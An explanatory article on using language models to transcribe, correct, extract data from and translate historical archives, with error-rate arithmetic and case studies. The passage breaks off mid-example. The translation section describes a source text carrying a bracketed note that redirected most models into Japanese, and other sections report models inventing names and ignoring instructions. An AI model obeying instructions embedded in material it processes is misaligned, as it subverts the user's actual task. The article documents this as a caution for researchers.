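# Using AI for transcription, translation, proofreading and archival research, and how far human checking can make the results reliable

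## The tasks, the kinds of error and what review does to them

Large language models are computer programs that continue text, trained on very large collections of writing. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, also accept images, so a historian can upload a photograph of a manuscript page and get back a typed copy. Scholars now use these models for much of their slow work, including reading old handwriting, translating sources, correcting texts and searching archives. The output is often very good, but it still contains errors that someone has to find.

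### The work and the people who check it

*Transcription* turns an image of writing into typed text. *Data extraction* also sorts the contents into fields, so that a page of a register becomes rows with a name, a date and a sum. *A Practitioner's Guide to Using Large Language Models and Generative AI* (Ferrara, 2026) lists vehicle registrations, German patents and city directories among the sources that economic historians have processed this way. *Translation* puts a source into another language. *Proofreading* can mean correcting the language and facts of a finished text, or comparing a copy with its original. *Archive search* ranges from finding one relevant letter to answering a question from thousands of pages. *From enthusiasm to disappointment and back again* (Jaskulski) describes a project on Venice between 1740 and 1808 in which models turned plain-language questions into queries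 on a database of land records.

In every task, the *draft* is the model's output before anyone has checked it, such as the typed letter that Gemini returns. The *reviewer* is the person who checks the draft against its source, such as an editor comparing the typed letter with the photograph. The amount of checking varies widely. According to *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026), the editors of the letters of the American presidents Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore go over every manuscript at least four times, with at least two people, and would let a model supply only the first draft. A historian with ten thousand photographs and no staff cannot check each one that thoroughly.

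### Why wrong output reads well

A language model produces text one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, based on the request, any image supplied and the text so far. The program picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and repeats. The finished text doesn't show which words came from the page and which the model supplied because they are common in similar text.

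OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that spelling and punctuation follow regular patterns, so mistakes in them disappear with enough training. A stranger's date of birth follows no pattern, and a model that has not learned it will most likely still produce a properly formatted date. Most tests make this worse by giving a blank no more credit than a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. On one set of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. A later model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time, with almost the same share of right answers.

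Older recognition software, which works mainly from the shapes of letters, makes errors that are easier to see. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition*, trained a recogniser of this type on medieval court rolls, and in one case it read "commune" as "tonmunti", which any Latinist would notice. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) calls such a mistake a non-word error, and a mistake that is a genuine word of the period a real-word error. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, compared five image-reading language models with two older recognisers on printed Greek and Arabic books, and found that the language models' wrong words were more often real ones.

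A *silent error* is one that nothing in the draft marks as doubtful. The Taylor and Fillmore editors got one from Gemini 3 Pro, which misread "Vetos" as "Votes" in a sentence about presidents rejecting bills. In *A Large Language Model Walks Into an Archive*, the historian Cameron Blevins describes another, from a version of ChatGPT that transcribed an 1886 letter announcing the birth of a girl. The model gave her name as Selia Etta instead of Delia Etta. She was named after her father's two sisters, and with that one letter wrong, the model's summary also missed why the name was chosen.

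### Measuring error

An *error rate* is the share of units that are wrong, where a unit may be a character, a word, a field or a sentence. To measure it one needs *ground truth*, a version that everyone agrees to treat as correct, such as an expert's checked transcription of the same page. *Character error rate* (CER) and *word error rate* (WER) then use one formula, which *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (2026) sets out for characters and Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, for words:

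error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of units that the draft has replaced with something else, D the number it has dropped, I the number it has added, and N the number of units in the correct text. Take an invented line from an account book:

- Correct text: Recd of Thos Hale four pounds for ye bay mare
- Draft: Recd of Mr Thos Hall four pounds for the mare

The correct text has 10 words and, counting spaces, 45 characters.

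| Difference | Kind of error | Character edits | Word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mr" added | invention | 3 | 1 |
| "Hale" becomes "Hall" | substitution | 1 | 1 |
| "ye" becomes "the" | silent modernisation | 2 | 1 |
| "bay" missing | omission | 4 | 1 |
| Total | | 10 | 4 |

The CER is 10/45, or 22%, and the WER is 4/10, or 40%. Good models do far better than this on legible English. But neither measure accounts for how much an error matters. In this line, the most serious mistake for a historian, which credits money to the wrong man, changes only one character, fewer than any of the others.

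Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, found the same problem on 175 pages from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship. Models replaced the names of people and countries with those of others, which barely changed the character error rate (CER). A low median CER could also hide serious failures. The model with the lowest median, 1.72%, read most pages almost perfectly but failed so badly on a few that its mean was 11.17%.

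The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Mark Humphries, in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, reports a WER of 4.42% for Gemini 3 Pro on English records of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and 1.33% when differences in capitals and punctuation are ignored. The right figure depends on the use. The *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) was designed with searching in mind, and gives correct word forms priority over typography and layout. A scholarly edition needs the stricter count, which includes capitals and punctuation.

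Ground truth can itself be wrong. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework*, Al-azzawi, Barney and colleagues (2026) found wrong transcriptions, badly cut lines and rotated images in standard collections of handwriting in Arabic script. Cleaning the data and retraining lowered the measured CER by up to 1.8 percentage points. For a draft with a CER of 1%, an uncertainty of that size would be larger than the error rate itself.

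### Four kinds of error and where to look for them

A *substitution* replaces the right character or word with a wrong one. A reviewer can spot "tonmunti" by reading the draft alone, but can catch "Hall" for "Hale" only by checking the letters on the page. In the Uruguayan archive, checking only the faint or blotted passages would have missed most of the names and phrases that the models swapped, because those were clearly legible in the image.

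An *invention* is text that has no basis in the source. To find one, the reviewer has to take each word of the draft and look for it on the page. Gardella and colleagues told their models to mark unreadable text as illegible, then gave them a region with no recoverable writing in it. Most models produced plausible words anyway, and different models produced different words. Models also added people to lists of names, even where the writing was clear.

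To find an *omission*, a reviewer has to read in the opposite direction, from the page to the draft, because a draft that skips a line often reads smoothly across the gap. Counting lines or entries in both is a quick first test. How often omissions occur depends on the software. On handwritten Arabic, *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (2026) attributes 47.7% of the errors of Tesseract, an older recogniser, to omission, against 11.9% for two general image-reading models. Inventions made up about 16% of those two models' errors and at most 3% of Tesseract's. The categories are rough, but a reviewer used to looking for gaps in older software's output will also have to look for additions when checking the newer models.

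In *silent modernisation* the model replaces an old or irregular spelling with a current one. Instructions do not reliably prevent this. In *Vision-Enabled LLMs in Historical Lexicography* (2025), a study of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Estonian-German dictionaries, the model kept updating old forms after being explicitly told not to. Models can also make the opposite error, and *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) found that GPT-4o had inserted archaic characters in 59% of its files of eighteenth-century Russian print. Reading for sense will not expose either error, so the reviewer has to compare spellings letter by letter. It helps to keep a list of the period forms that a given model tends to change.

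Lee and colleagues measured this tendency. They printed ordinary modern text after scrambling the inner letters of some words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd", and had 15 systems extract the text, with no instructions about the odd spellings. On the English pages, neither the older recognisers nor Gemini-3-Flash ever restored the normal word, but Qwen3.5-4B restored 27% of the scrambled words and olmOCR-2-7B 59%. So only some models have this fault, and a scholar who needs exact spelling can test for it before choosing one. In some models the scrambling also raised the error rate on nearby untouched words, by up to seven times.

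The same kinds of error occur outside transcription. A translation can give a word the wrong sense, add or lose a clause, or replace an older concept with a present-day term. In an archive search, an omission is a document missing from the results, which checking those results will not reveal. An invention is a reference to something that does not exist, a failure Ferrara warns of.

### Errors left after review

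Suppose a draft of 10,000 words contains 200 wrong ones, an error rate of 2%. The reviewer marks 160 words as wrong, and 140 of them are. The *catch rate*, or recall, is the share of the draft's errors that the reviewer finds, here 140 of 200, or 70%. *Precision* is the share of the marked words that are real errors, here 140 of 160, or 87.5%. The other 20 marks are *false alarms*, correct words that the reviewer took for mistakes. On a second look, the reviewer leaves ten of these alone and changes the other ten, which introduces errors into about 0.1% of the draft's 9,800 correct words.

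Write e for the draft's error rate, d for the catch rate and f for the rate at which the reviewer spoils correct units. The error rate after review, r, is then

r = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer introduces. In a 10,000-word text with e = 2%, d = 70% and f = 0.1%, the reviewer misses 60 of the 200 errors and adds about 10. About 0.7% of the words remain wrong, so review reduces the number of errors by nearly two thirds.

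A much better draft might have e = 0.2%, or 20 wrong words in 10,000. If rarer mistakes are easier to overlook, the catch rate might fall to 40%, while f stays at 0.1%. The reviewer would then correct 8 errors, miss 12 and again spoil about 10 correct words. That would leave about 22 errors, or 0.22%, slightly more than in the original draft. All these values are illustrative; real reviewers' catch rates vary widely with the text and the task.

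Review lowers the error rate only if it removes more errors than it adds:

ed > (1 − e)f

The same condition, solved for e, is e > f/(d + f). For the second reviewer the break-even point is a draft error rate of about 0.25%, and review would make a cleaner draft worse. Even a reviewer who caught every error would leave about 0.1% of the words wrong if they still introduced new errors at rate f. With very clean drafts it therefore helps to make fewer unnecessary changes, for instance by checking the source again before altering anything.

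Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, works out the same balance for language models that revise answers. If 75% of the answers are right initially, the rate of correcting wrong ones must be more than three times the rate of spoiling right ones for accuracy to improve; at 95% the factor is nineteen. In one of Reitich's experiments, the model Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems again with access to another model's worked solutions. It corrected 32 wrong answers but spoiled 114 right ones, and accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) reports that, on historical texts, correction by a language model lowered the overall accuracy of every system that used it. In one instance, the correction changed the correct Latin "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores".

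The formula assumes that whoever catches an error also repairs it correctly. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and multiplies the catch rate by a separate rate of successful repair. In its tests, an automatic checker looked up models' chemical claims in databases. Repair succeeded for 80% to 97% of the errors caught, while the catch rate ranged from 19% to 94% depending on the type of claim, so finding the errors was the hard part. A reviewer with a legible manuscript on the screen is in a similar position, because the correct reading is there to copy. If the page is damaged or the translation is difficult, the reviewer can catch an error and still fail to repair it.

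A second simplification is that every error counts the same. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini correct their recogniser's output without showing it the manuscript. The WER fell from 17.8% to 11.9% across their test cases, but rose in one case from 14% to 19%. In four lines of a further case, which they examined by hand, the recogniser had made ten errors, nine of them misspellings or nonsense that a reader could notice and one a plausible wrong word. Gemini's version had only four errors, but three were silent, including a changed word where the manuscript is especially clear. Judged by r alone, the correction was a success, but Zhang and colleagues advise users never to work from the corrected text without the recogniser's own version beside it.

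## Transcribing historical documents and extracting data from them

Scholars can transcribe photographed pages with either a recogniser trained on a particular script or hand, or a general model, such as Gemini or Claude, that reads the page image directly. Many projects now combine the two, using a language model to correct the recogniser's output.

### Trained recognisers and general models

A recogniser works in steps. For the medieval court rolls, Zhang and colleagues used one neural network to find the lines of writing and cut the page into strips, one per line. A second network moved along each strip and calculated the probability of each letter in every narrow slice. A decoder then turned these probabilities into words.

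The second network learns from strips of manuscript paired with correct text. The team prepared 4,029 lines. Their two specialists estimate that a case of about fifteen lines took at least an hour to transcribe and another quarter of an hour to check, which comes to well over 300 hours for the whole set. Training on these lines gave a word error rate of 20.6%, compared with 60% to 81% for existing recognisers trained on other medieval manuscripts.

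Isom (2025), in *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis*, avoided most of that labour on similar rolls. He had Claude 3.7 Sonnet correct an older recogniser's output twice, dropped the lines where the two runs differed from each other or differed greatly from the original output, and trained a new recogniser on the rest. The new recogniser reached a CER of 5.25%. The reference text for that measurement also seems to have come from Claude, so the figure may show how closely the recogniser matches Claude's transcription rather than how accurately it reads the rolls.

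The commercial platform Transkribus lets scholars train a recogniser without programming. According to Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026), this helps most with large collections of similar documents, but the company keeps the underlying model and customers can't easily use it elsewhere. Transkribus also offers ready-made recognisers. Prokop (2026), in *Introducing Text Titan II*, reports that its newest general recogniser, trained on more than 250 million words of print and handwriting, has a character error rate (CER) about 47% lower on average than its predecessor's. This is the company's own figure, and because it is relative, it could mean a fall from 10% to 5.3% or from 2% to 1.1%. A project still has to measure the error rate on its own pages.

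A general model needs no training by the user, but it can fail badly on difficult writing. In late 2025 Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro images of their 20 test cases without any help from the recogniser. It transcribed three with a WER below 30% and six with a WER between 32% and 94%. For two it returned nothing, and for nine it invented lines. They had told it to make its best guess and never to mark doubt, so it had no way to report an unreadable line. Results like these go out of date quickly. The previous version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had not produced a reasonable transcription of any case.

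More recent tests show that accuracy on handwriting depends heavily on the material. *ATHAAR* (November 2026) tested models on medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts. Gemini 3 Flash did best in every experiment, with a CER between 16.3% and 21.7%. Its WER was three to four times as high, because one misread dot makes a whole Arabic word count as wrong. A draft with more than half its words wrong may help a reader find a passage, but it is too inaccurate to quote. By contrast, Mark Humphries had measured a WER of 4.42% for the related Gemini 3 Pro on English records of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

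As with the court rolls, a specialised model lost its advantage on the Arabic manuscripts, which were unlike its training data. CHURRO, a model built for historical documents, had a CER between 59% and 120%. The rate can exceed 100% because added characters count as errors, and CHURRO often kept producing text after the manuscript's text had ended.

### How expected words repair and corrupt a reading

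Nobody can read the court rolls from the letter shapes alone. The scribes left letters out of about half the words, and they wrote "i", "n" and "m" as one, two and three identical short strokes, so a row of strokes can stand for several different sequences of letters. A trained reader settles the matter by knowing which Latin word would fit. Software does something similar when it weighs how well each reading matches the ink against how likely the words are:

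odds of A over B = (fit of A to the ink / fit of B) × (how expected A is / how expected B is)

In the invented line from an account book, Thos Hale paid four pounds for a mare. Suppose the ink fits "Hale" five times as well as "Hall", but the software has learned that "Hall" is twenty times as common. The odds are then 20/5, or four to one, in favour of "Hall", which is wrong. If a blot makes "pounds" look equally like "pomids", the software chooses correctly because it has learned that "pounds" is the more likely word.

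These numbers are made up, and a general model does not carry out this sum explicitly, but the sum explains a pattern that recurs in the measured results. Expecting likely text helps a model read common words and set phrases correctly, but makes it more likely to misread anything rare, such as an unusual surname, an odd date or an old spelling.

Zhang and colleagues lowered their recogniser's WER from 20.6% to 17.8% by adding a table of which Latin word tends to follow which, built from their own training text. When they built the table from a library of 215 million words of Latin instead, the WER rose by about 1%. The library is mostly literature, philosophy and other learned works, which were presumably a poor guide to what a court clerk would write.

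Gemini 3 Pro then corrected the text without access to the image, lowering the WER to 11.9% and improving 19 of the 20 cases. In the lines the team examined by hand, Gemini recovered "provisum" from the recogniser's "peris" and "sectam" from "seatm". It also changed a correct "ea" to "eam" and dropped the word "totius" from a phrase about the counsel of the whole kingdom. Without the image, it could not check whether an odd reading was correct.

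The team also trained a second recogniser, TrOCR, which was more prone to guessing. When it could not read a word, it often supplied a grammatical Latin word that did not fit the case. TrOCR's word error rate was lower than the first recogniser's before correction (16.3% against 17.8%) but higher after Gemini corrected both (14.9% against 11.9%). Nonsense words make errors easier for a corrector to find, and TrOCR had produced fewer of them.

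### Correcting with the image in view

One remedy is to have a language model correct the recogniser's first draft while viewing the page image, as in Isom's method. Further passes write out the abbreviations, check the names and add other possible readings of a name in square brackets. On four pleas in heavily abbreviated Latin, the final word error rate was between 2.0% and 6.3%.

The scoring was lenient, since a wrong name did not count as an error if the right one appeared in the brackets. A few wrong words could change what a case was about. In one plea, a dispute over a bullock ("unius boviculi") became a dispute over goods ("bonorum"). In another, a butt of wine called Romney became a butt called "Fower".

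The case with a WER of 6.2%, in which Alicia Shelley accused two men of abducting her, shows that these figures can be hard to interpret. The workflow made 34 errors against a 551-word reference text, but that text was a printed edition that abridges the roll. Sixteen errors were insertions, including procedural text that the editor had left out and the model's own bracketed alternatives. Excluding all the insertions would lower the rate to 3.3%.

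Some of the remaining errors are ones a historian would mind most. The model misread the surname Elryngton as Baryngton, in a hand where capital E and B look alike. Its transcription also disagreed with the edition about the date of the record, the place and hour of the abduction and the name of a guarantor. Isom thinks the model's longer wording for the date of the marriage may be closer to the roll than the edition's. The WER gives all such differences equal weight, and someone would have to check the parchment to settle them.

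A separate recogniser adds little if a strong model can already read the material. On eighteenth-century Russian print, *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* found that models given both the page image and a draft transcription did no better than when they read the page alone. They appeared to largely ignore the draft. When models corrected the drafts without seeing the page, they made them worse. A recogniser's draft was more useful on the court rolls, where Gemini alone invented whole lines. With the draft, its transcription stayed much closer to the text.

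### When automatic correction helps and when it harms

Libraries hold millions of pages of old machine-read text and cannot afford to scan the originals again, so there is great interest in correcting the text alone. Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*, tried ten language models on the output of five recognition programs, using 94 hand-transcribed passages from Swiss newspapers. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* used one small model, Qwen3 8B, on Spanish scholarship about the Visigoths. In the *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, four teams corrected English, French and German newspapers and books. All the corrections were made without page images. The table shows selected results; the figures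 for German books use a close variant of CER.

| Draft | Corrector | CER before | CER after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss newspapers, read by EasyOCR | GPT-4o | 10.88% | 5.09% |
| Swiss newspapers, read by Google Document AI | GPT-4o | 2.90% | 3.03% |
| Swiss newspapers, read by Apple Vision | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.66% | 2.46% |
| Swiss newspapers, read by Apple Vision | Qwen3 32B | 3.66% | 4.80% |
| Spanish scholarship, read by Marker | Qwen3 8B | 1.30% | 17.18% |
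| German books, clean images | BnF-Mistral | 0.40% | 0.29% |
| German books, heavily degraded images | BnF-Mistral | 5.46% | 0.82% |

How much AI correction helps depends heavily on the quality of the draft. GPT-4o halved the errors in EasyOCR's poor text but slightly increased those in Google's good text. The winning system in the competition, built by the French national library and the company Mistral AI, removed 85% of the errors from the worst German drafts but only about 28% from the cleanest. The break-even condition for human review, ed > (1 − e)f, also applies to machines. A machine correcting a clean draft has few errors to fix and many correct words it could change by mistake.

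Correcting a poor draft with a language model does not always improve it. Qwen3 8B made even a Spanish draft with a character error rate (CER) of nearly 11% worse, while BnF-Mistral improved a draft with a CER of 0.4%. The two models differed in f, the rate at which a corrector introduces errors into correct text.

Konstantinidis and colleagues found that the stronger models stayed closer to the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the character error rate by 44.5% on average, while Qwen3 32B raised it by 2.4% because it tended to add its own text. Yet Qwen3 32B lowered the average word error rate by more than a third. It corrected many words but added characters elsewhere, so a project measuring only the word error rate would have missed the added characters.

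The Spanish result is worse. The CER rose from 1.3% to 17.2%, although the model had an instruction to keep the content exactly as it was. Much of the increase probably came from longer stretches of added or missing text, since a few changes like the one from Latin "possessores" to Spanish "poseedores" can't raise the CER that much. The model sometimes returned explanations in place of a corrected paragraph.

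How safely a model corrects text depends on more than its size. BnF-Mistral, which is smaller than Qwen3 32B, was trained further on French library documents from before 1900, then on about 10,000 pairs of faulty and correct text. Its developers also added a step that checked corrections for invented text, omissions and needless changes, and sent suspicious ones back for up to three more attempts. The share of corrections flagged as suspicious fell from 42% to 6%. Training on such text pairs was not enough by itself, since another team's specially trained model finished behind the British Library's entry, which used ordinary models with a careful instruction.

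Overall, BnF-Mistral cut the error rate from 2.26% to 0.50%, under scoring that ignored capitals and punctuation.

An average can also hide rare but serious failures. One system improved far more French passages than it worsened, but a few bad failures raised the overall error rate from 1.76% to 1.85%. The same team rejected any correction shorter than 0.35 times or longer than 2.8 times the original. That rule would stop an answer that ran on far too long, but it would let through a paragraph that had lost half its sentences. A much narrower limit would be more useful where a correction should hardly change the length.

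A project can measure f, the share of correct words that the corrector spoils, before it corrects anything. It runs the corrector over a few pages whose text is known to be right and counts the changes to the wording, all of which are errors. If the corrector spoils 0.5% of correct words and fixes 70% of the errors in an ordinary draft, it breaks even at a draft error rate of about 0.7%, and drafts with fewer errors than that are better left uncorrected.

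### Setting up the work

The first step is to prepare a set of test pages. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* suggests using 10 to 20 pages to adapt its tests to a new collection. It makes sense to choose both ordinary and difficult pages, as Zhang and colleagues did, and to transcribe them by hand before looking at any AI draft. Pages from a published edition make a poor test because the model may have learned the printed text during training. The Russian study avoided this problem by using books whose text had never been published in digital form.

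The test should compare ways of working as well as models. On the Russian books, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a character error rate (CER) of 3.36% when it saw whole pages and 9.35% when it saw one line at a time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with single lines, with a CER of 5.63%, compared with 7.32% for whole pages. The test should also look at the worst page, because Gemini's CER ranged from 0.14% to 20.95% across documents, and a project that plans its checking around the average will be unprepared for the bad ones.

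The next step is to write the instruction, which should ask for the original spelling, capitals, punctuation and line breaks, and say how to handle abbreviations and words written between the lines. Naming the letters that belong to the period can help. In the Russian study, a detailed instruction in Russian, which also listed older letters that the printers no longer used, lowered the CER of several models by up to two percentage points. A detailed instruction in English sometimes raised it, so the wording needs testing too. Even when told to preserve the old spelling, the best model got nearly 10% of the period letters wrong.

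The instruction should also give the model a way to mark doubtful readings, such as a fixed mark for unreadable text and square brackets for other possible readings. Brackets worked well in the plea about the wine, where Isom's workflow replaced the recogniser's "Grome" with the correct "Brome" and kept "Grome" as an alternative. In another plea, the right name, Calney, was not among the alternatives. So a reviewer can use the marks to decide where to look first, but can't assume unmarked words are correct. Mattingly (2026), in *Where the Readings Disagree*, marks doubtful words without asking the model to identify them, by running it five times on the same page and colouring the words that change.

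Reviewers also save time if they can find each transcribed line on the page. *Impact of Iterative Fine-Tuning on Transcription Accuracy in Complex Historical Sanskrit Manuscripts* (2026) used an instruction to return the outline of every line of writing along with its text. Some newer tools give the positions of single words. Active History mentions one, Hunyuan OCR, which lets users search for a word and see it highlighted on the image.

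Extracting data needs one more decision, because a database field can hold either what the page says or what someone worked out from it. These belong in separate fields. An invented entry from a prison register of 1839 might look like this:

| Item | Read on the page | Inferred | Confidence | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Ant.o Pérez | Antonio Pérez, from a common abbreviation | high | model, version and date; checked by a reviewer |
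| Age | 30 | | high | model, version and date; checked by a reviewer |
| Year of birth | | about 1809, from the age and the date of entry | medium | calculated; not checked |
| Outcome | illegible | | low | model, version and date; not checked |

Recording a confidence level for each field shows the reviewer where to look. If a record has ten fields and each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, nearly 10% of records will contain an error. With only one warning for the whole record, the reviewer would have to check all ten fields to find the doubtful one. The last column is the *provenance record*, a note of which model or person produced each value, when, and whether anyone has verified it. If a model version later turns out to misread a certain letter, the project can find every value that version produced.

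### The Havana prison registers

A project on the royal prison of colonial Havana uses most of these measures together. *The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) describes the prison's nineteenth-century registers, which fill twelve volumes and tens of thousands of pages. For thousands of prisoners, clerks recorded name, age, legal status, the charge, who made the arrest and what happened to them later. Yaimara Izaguirre, a historian in Havana, photographed the volumes page by page during long power cuts and shortages. She and three colleagues in Glasgow lead the project, and a team that small could not have transcribed the registers by hand.

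The model reads the notaries' handwriting quickly and mostly accurately. Sanjurjo found that it typically errs by leaving something out, such as a marginal note, a second offence or the short line recording a prisoner's death. He considers this more dangerous than inventing details, which anyone can catch by checking them against the page, because an omission goes unnoticed until someone looks for it.

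That is persuasive for registers like these. But a reviewer can find an invented detail only by checking that detail, and the models that Gardella and colleagues tested on the Uruguayan archive invented names. The typical error depends on the documents and the model, so each project team has to find out which errors are typical in its own work.

Omissions also bias counts downward. Misread ages may roughly cancel out in an average if they are as often too high as too low, but a missed death can only lower the death count. If 100 prisoners died and the model overlooked 20 of the notes recording their deaths, the database would show 80 deaths, and a historian could easily mistake the lower figure for a fact about the prison. An empty field makes this worse if it can mean either that the clerk wrote nothing or that the model missed what he wrote, so the reviewer should record which.

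The team calls its approach "verification by design". Each page gets two readings, and neither reader sees the other's work. Every field has its own confidence level. The database stores what was written on the page separately from what someone inferred, along with the evidence for each inference. Corrections are logged in the order they were made, so that no one silently overwrites an earlier value. Each value is stored with its model, version, date and verification status. People make the decisions that change how the record is interpreted, together with the colleagues in Havana who know the books best.

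The double reading is the step aimed most directly at omissions. If only one reading includes a note about a death, comparing the two reveals the omission. But if both readings miss the same faint note in the margin, the comparison won't reveal it, so someone still has to check a sample of pages just for writing that is missing from the database.

The researchers also asked models to write short biographies of the prisoners. The models kept writing stories of hardship, effort and redemption, even when instructed not to, although the registers mostly record repeat offences, transfers, fever and releases without comment. This resembles the way a model can misread a rare surname as a more familiar one.

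Sanjurjo gives no error rates and says the models' biases on Spanish colonial records remain largely unmeasured. The project is carefully designed to find errors, but no one has yet published a count of how many it finds.

### Checking a ledger by its own sums

Some documents contain figures that can be used to check a transcription. In a merchant's daybook, for example, the quantities, prices and totals have to agree. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, a post mainly about an anonymous sketchbook, Humphries (2026) describes using this to check an existing 8,002-row transcription of the daybook of the firm Shipboy & Henry. He gave GPT-6.2 Astra 353 images and the transcription, which he asked it to examine and correct.

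In a few hours, the model checked the arithmetic across thousands of quantities, item prices, subtotals and account totals, and edited the transcription accordingly. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 had done the same task less thoroughly and less well.

For example, suppose a draft reads "1 yard of linen at 2s 3d, 15s 9d". One yard should come to 2s 3d, so something is wrong. At 12 pence to the shilling, seven yards would come to 189 pence, or exactly 15s 9d, and a handwritten 7 can look like a 1. This doesn't prove that the clerk wrote a 7, because the price or the amount could be wrong instead. If the amount also fits the subtotal below it, the error is probably in the quantity or the price, and the transcriber can check both against the image.

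Sums can also reveal some omissions, which are among the hardest errors to spot by reading. If the draft skips a priced row, the difference between the subtotal and the sum of the remaining rows is the missing amount, which the reviewer can then look for on the page.

Checking that the entries add up to the totals can only catch errors in the numbers being added. The totals will still match if the model misreads a customer's name, a date or a product ("linen" for "linseed"), or if it misreads or omits a note that a servant collected the goods. They will also match if it turns "3 at 4d" into "4 at 3d", since both come to a shilling. Two errors in the same column can cancel, and if a whole account is missing along with its total, the remaining accounts still balance. This check could be very useful to a historian of prices, but someone studying who bought what from whom would still need to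 check the names and goods against the images.

If the clerk added a column wrongly, a faithful transcription will fail the arithmetic test, and a model told to make the sums agree may replace his total with the correct one. A historian studying the clerk's errors, or whether he cheated a customer, would then lose the evidence. The database therefore needs separate fields for the written and calculated figures, and a log that records the old value and the reason for every edit.

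Humphries reports no error rate for the ledger before or after the check, so the number of errors it removed is unknown. A reviewer could find out by randomly sampling rows from the corrected version, including those where the sums already agree, and comparing every field with the image.

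## Translating texts with language models

Errors are harder to count in a translation than in a transcription, where almost every character has one correct reading, because two good translators will word the same passage differently and both can be right. A reader who doesn't know the source language can't see the errors at all. Some details are still either right or wrong, such as who paid whom, how much, and whether a witness confirmed or denied a claim. Much of the preparation for a translation is settling these details before the model starts.

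### Preparing and running a translation

The first step is to identify the translation's purpose and reader, because they determine how accurate it has to be. *Translation & Language Work* (2026), a guide for humanities scholars, describes uses that range from getting the gist of a passage to supporting arguments that depend on exact wording. A rough translation is good enough for scanning a large collection, since the scholar will go back to the original of anything that looks relevant. For publication, according to the guide, the translation must be the scholar's own, and checking every phrase may take as much time as the model saved. The instruction to the model should state the purpose and reader, for example that the translation is for a historian of credit who reads no Dutch. It might also ask the model to stay close to the wording and leave sums in guilders.

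The model also needs information about who wrote the text, to whom, when and about what. In a Korean dialogue at an apple stall, the seller calls an elderly customer "grandmother", a polite way to address a stranger. Most of the models that Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) tested translated this as "Grandma", which implies in English that the customer is the seller's relative. A mistake like that could lead a researcher to add a stranger to a family tree. Including one sentence about the speakers in the prompt would probably prevent it.

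Names and specialist terms go into a *glossary*, which lists the project's chosen translation of each. The organisers of the annual Conference on Machine Translation, WMT (2025), described general translation between well-resourced languages as nearly human in quality, but considered the correct and consistent use of specialist terms, in fields such as law and finance, "far from being solved".

A glossary helps only if the system follows it. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *North Small Translate* for Cohere, which makes its own translation models. The general models Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Large 3 scored 92.1 and 91.2 for terminology, while DeepL NextGen scored 47.8 and Google Translate 38.1. A model can also insert glossary terms that don't belong in the passage. To train against this, the Cohere team added irrelevant entries to half of the glossaries and told the model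 that some might not apply. A scholar with a long glossary can give the same warning, or send only the entries that occur in the passage.

Passages should be long enough for the model to see what each pronoun refers to. In a Spanish will, "su casa" can mean his house, her house or their house, and the answer may be in the previous paragraph. It is best to send a letter whole and a long document several paragraphs at a time, with the preceding paragraphs as context. However, a system that does well on short passages may do badly on very long ones. In Cohere's tests, Gemma 4 31B and DeepL NextGen had similar scores for general quality (79.5 and 81.4), but on long texts Gemma scored 19.4 and DeepL 56.5. A trial should therefore use passages of the length the project will send.

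Numbering the source paragraphs and asking the model to use the same numbers in its translation keeps the two texts aligned. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere discarded any training pair in which the source and translation had different numbers of lines or paragraphs. A scholar can run the same check on a draft in seconds, although it will find only missing lines or paragraphs and won't detect a clause missing from within one.

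The source text also needs clear marks around it, so that the model doesn't treat part of it as an instruction. One text for translation into French began with a bracketed note saying that the target language should be Japanese. Most of the language models that Zouhar and colleagues tested followed the note and answered in Japanese, while Google Translate translated the note.

Finally, before anyone sees a draft, someone who knows the source writes down the points that must come out right. Names, dates, sums and negations always belong on this list, and so do words with two possible senses. Take an invented sentence from a French letter: "L'ancien évêque n'a reçu Mme Lacaze que le 3 mars." The list might read:

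- "Ancien" before the noun means a former bishop, not an old one.
- "Ne … que" means "only", so he did receive her, but not before 3 March.
- The name is Lacaze, with a z.

The list can go into the instructions to the model, and the reviewer can also use it as a checklist. When an argument depends on a particular phrase, the humanities guide suggests asking the model for other possible translations. These may reveal a choice that a fluent draft hides.

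### Marking a translation

*Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM) is a scheme for counting translation errors. Professional translators mark each wrong stretch of text and label it by type (such as mistranslation or grammar) and severity (major or minor). A formula then adds up the penalties. Suppose a major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, and a model has produced "The old bishop did not receive Mme Lacase the 3 March."

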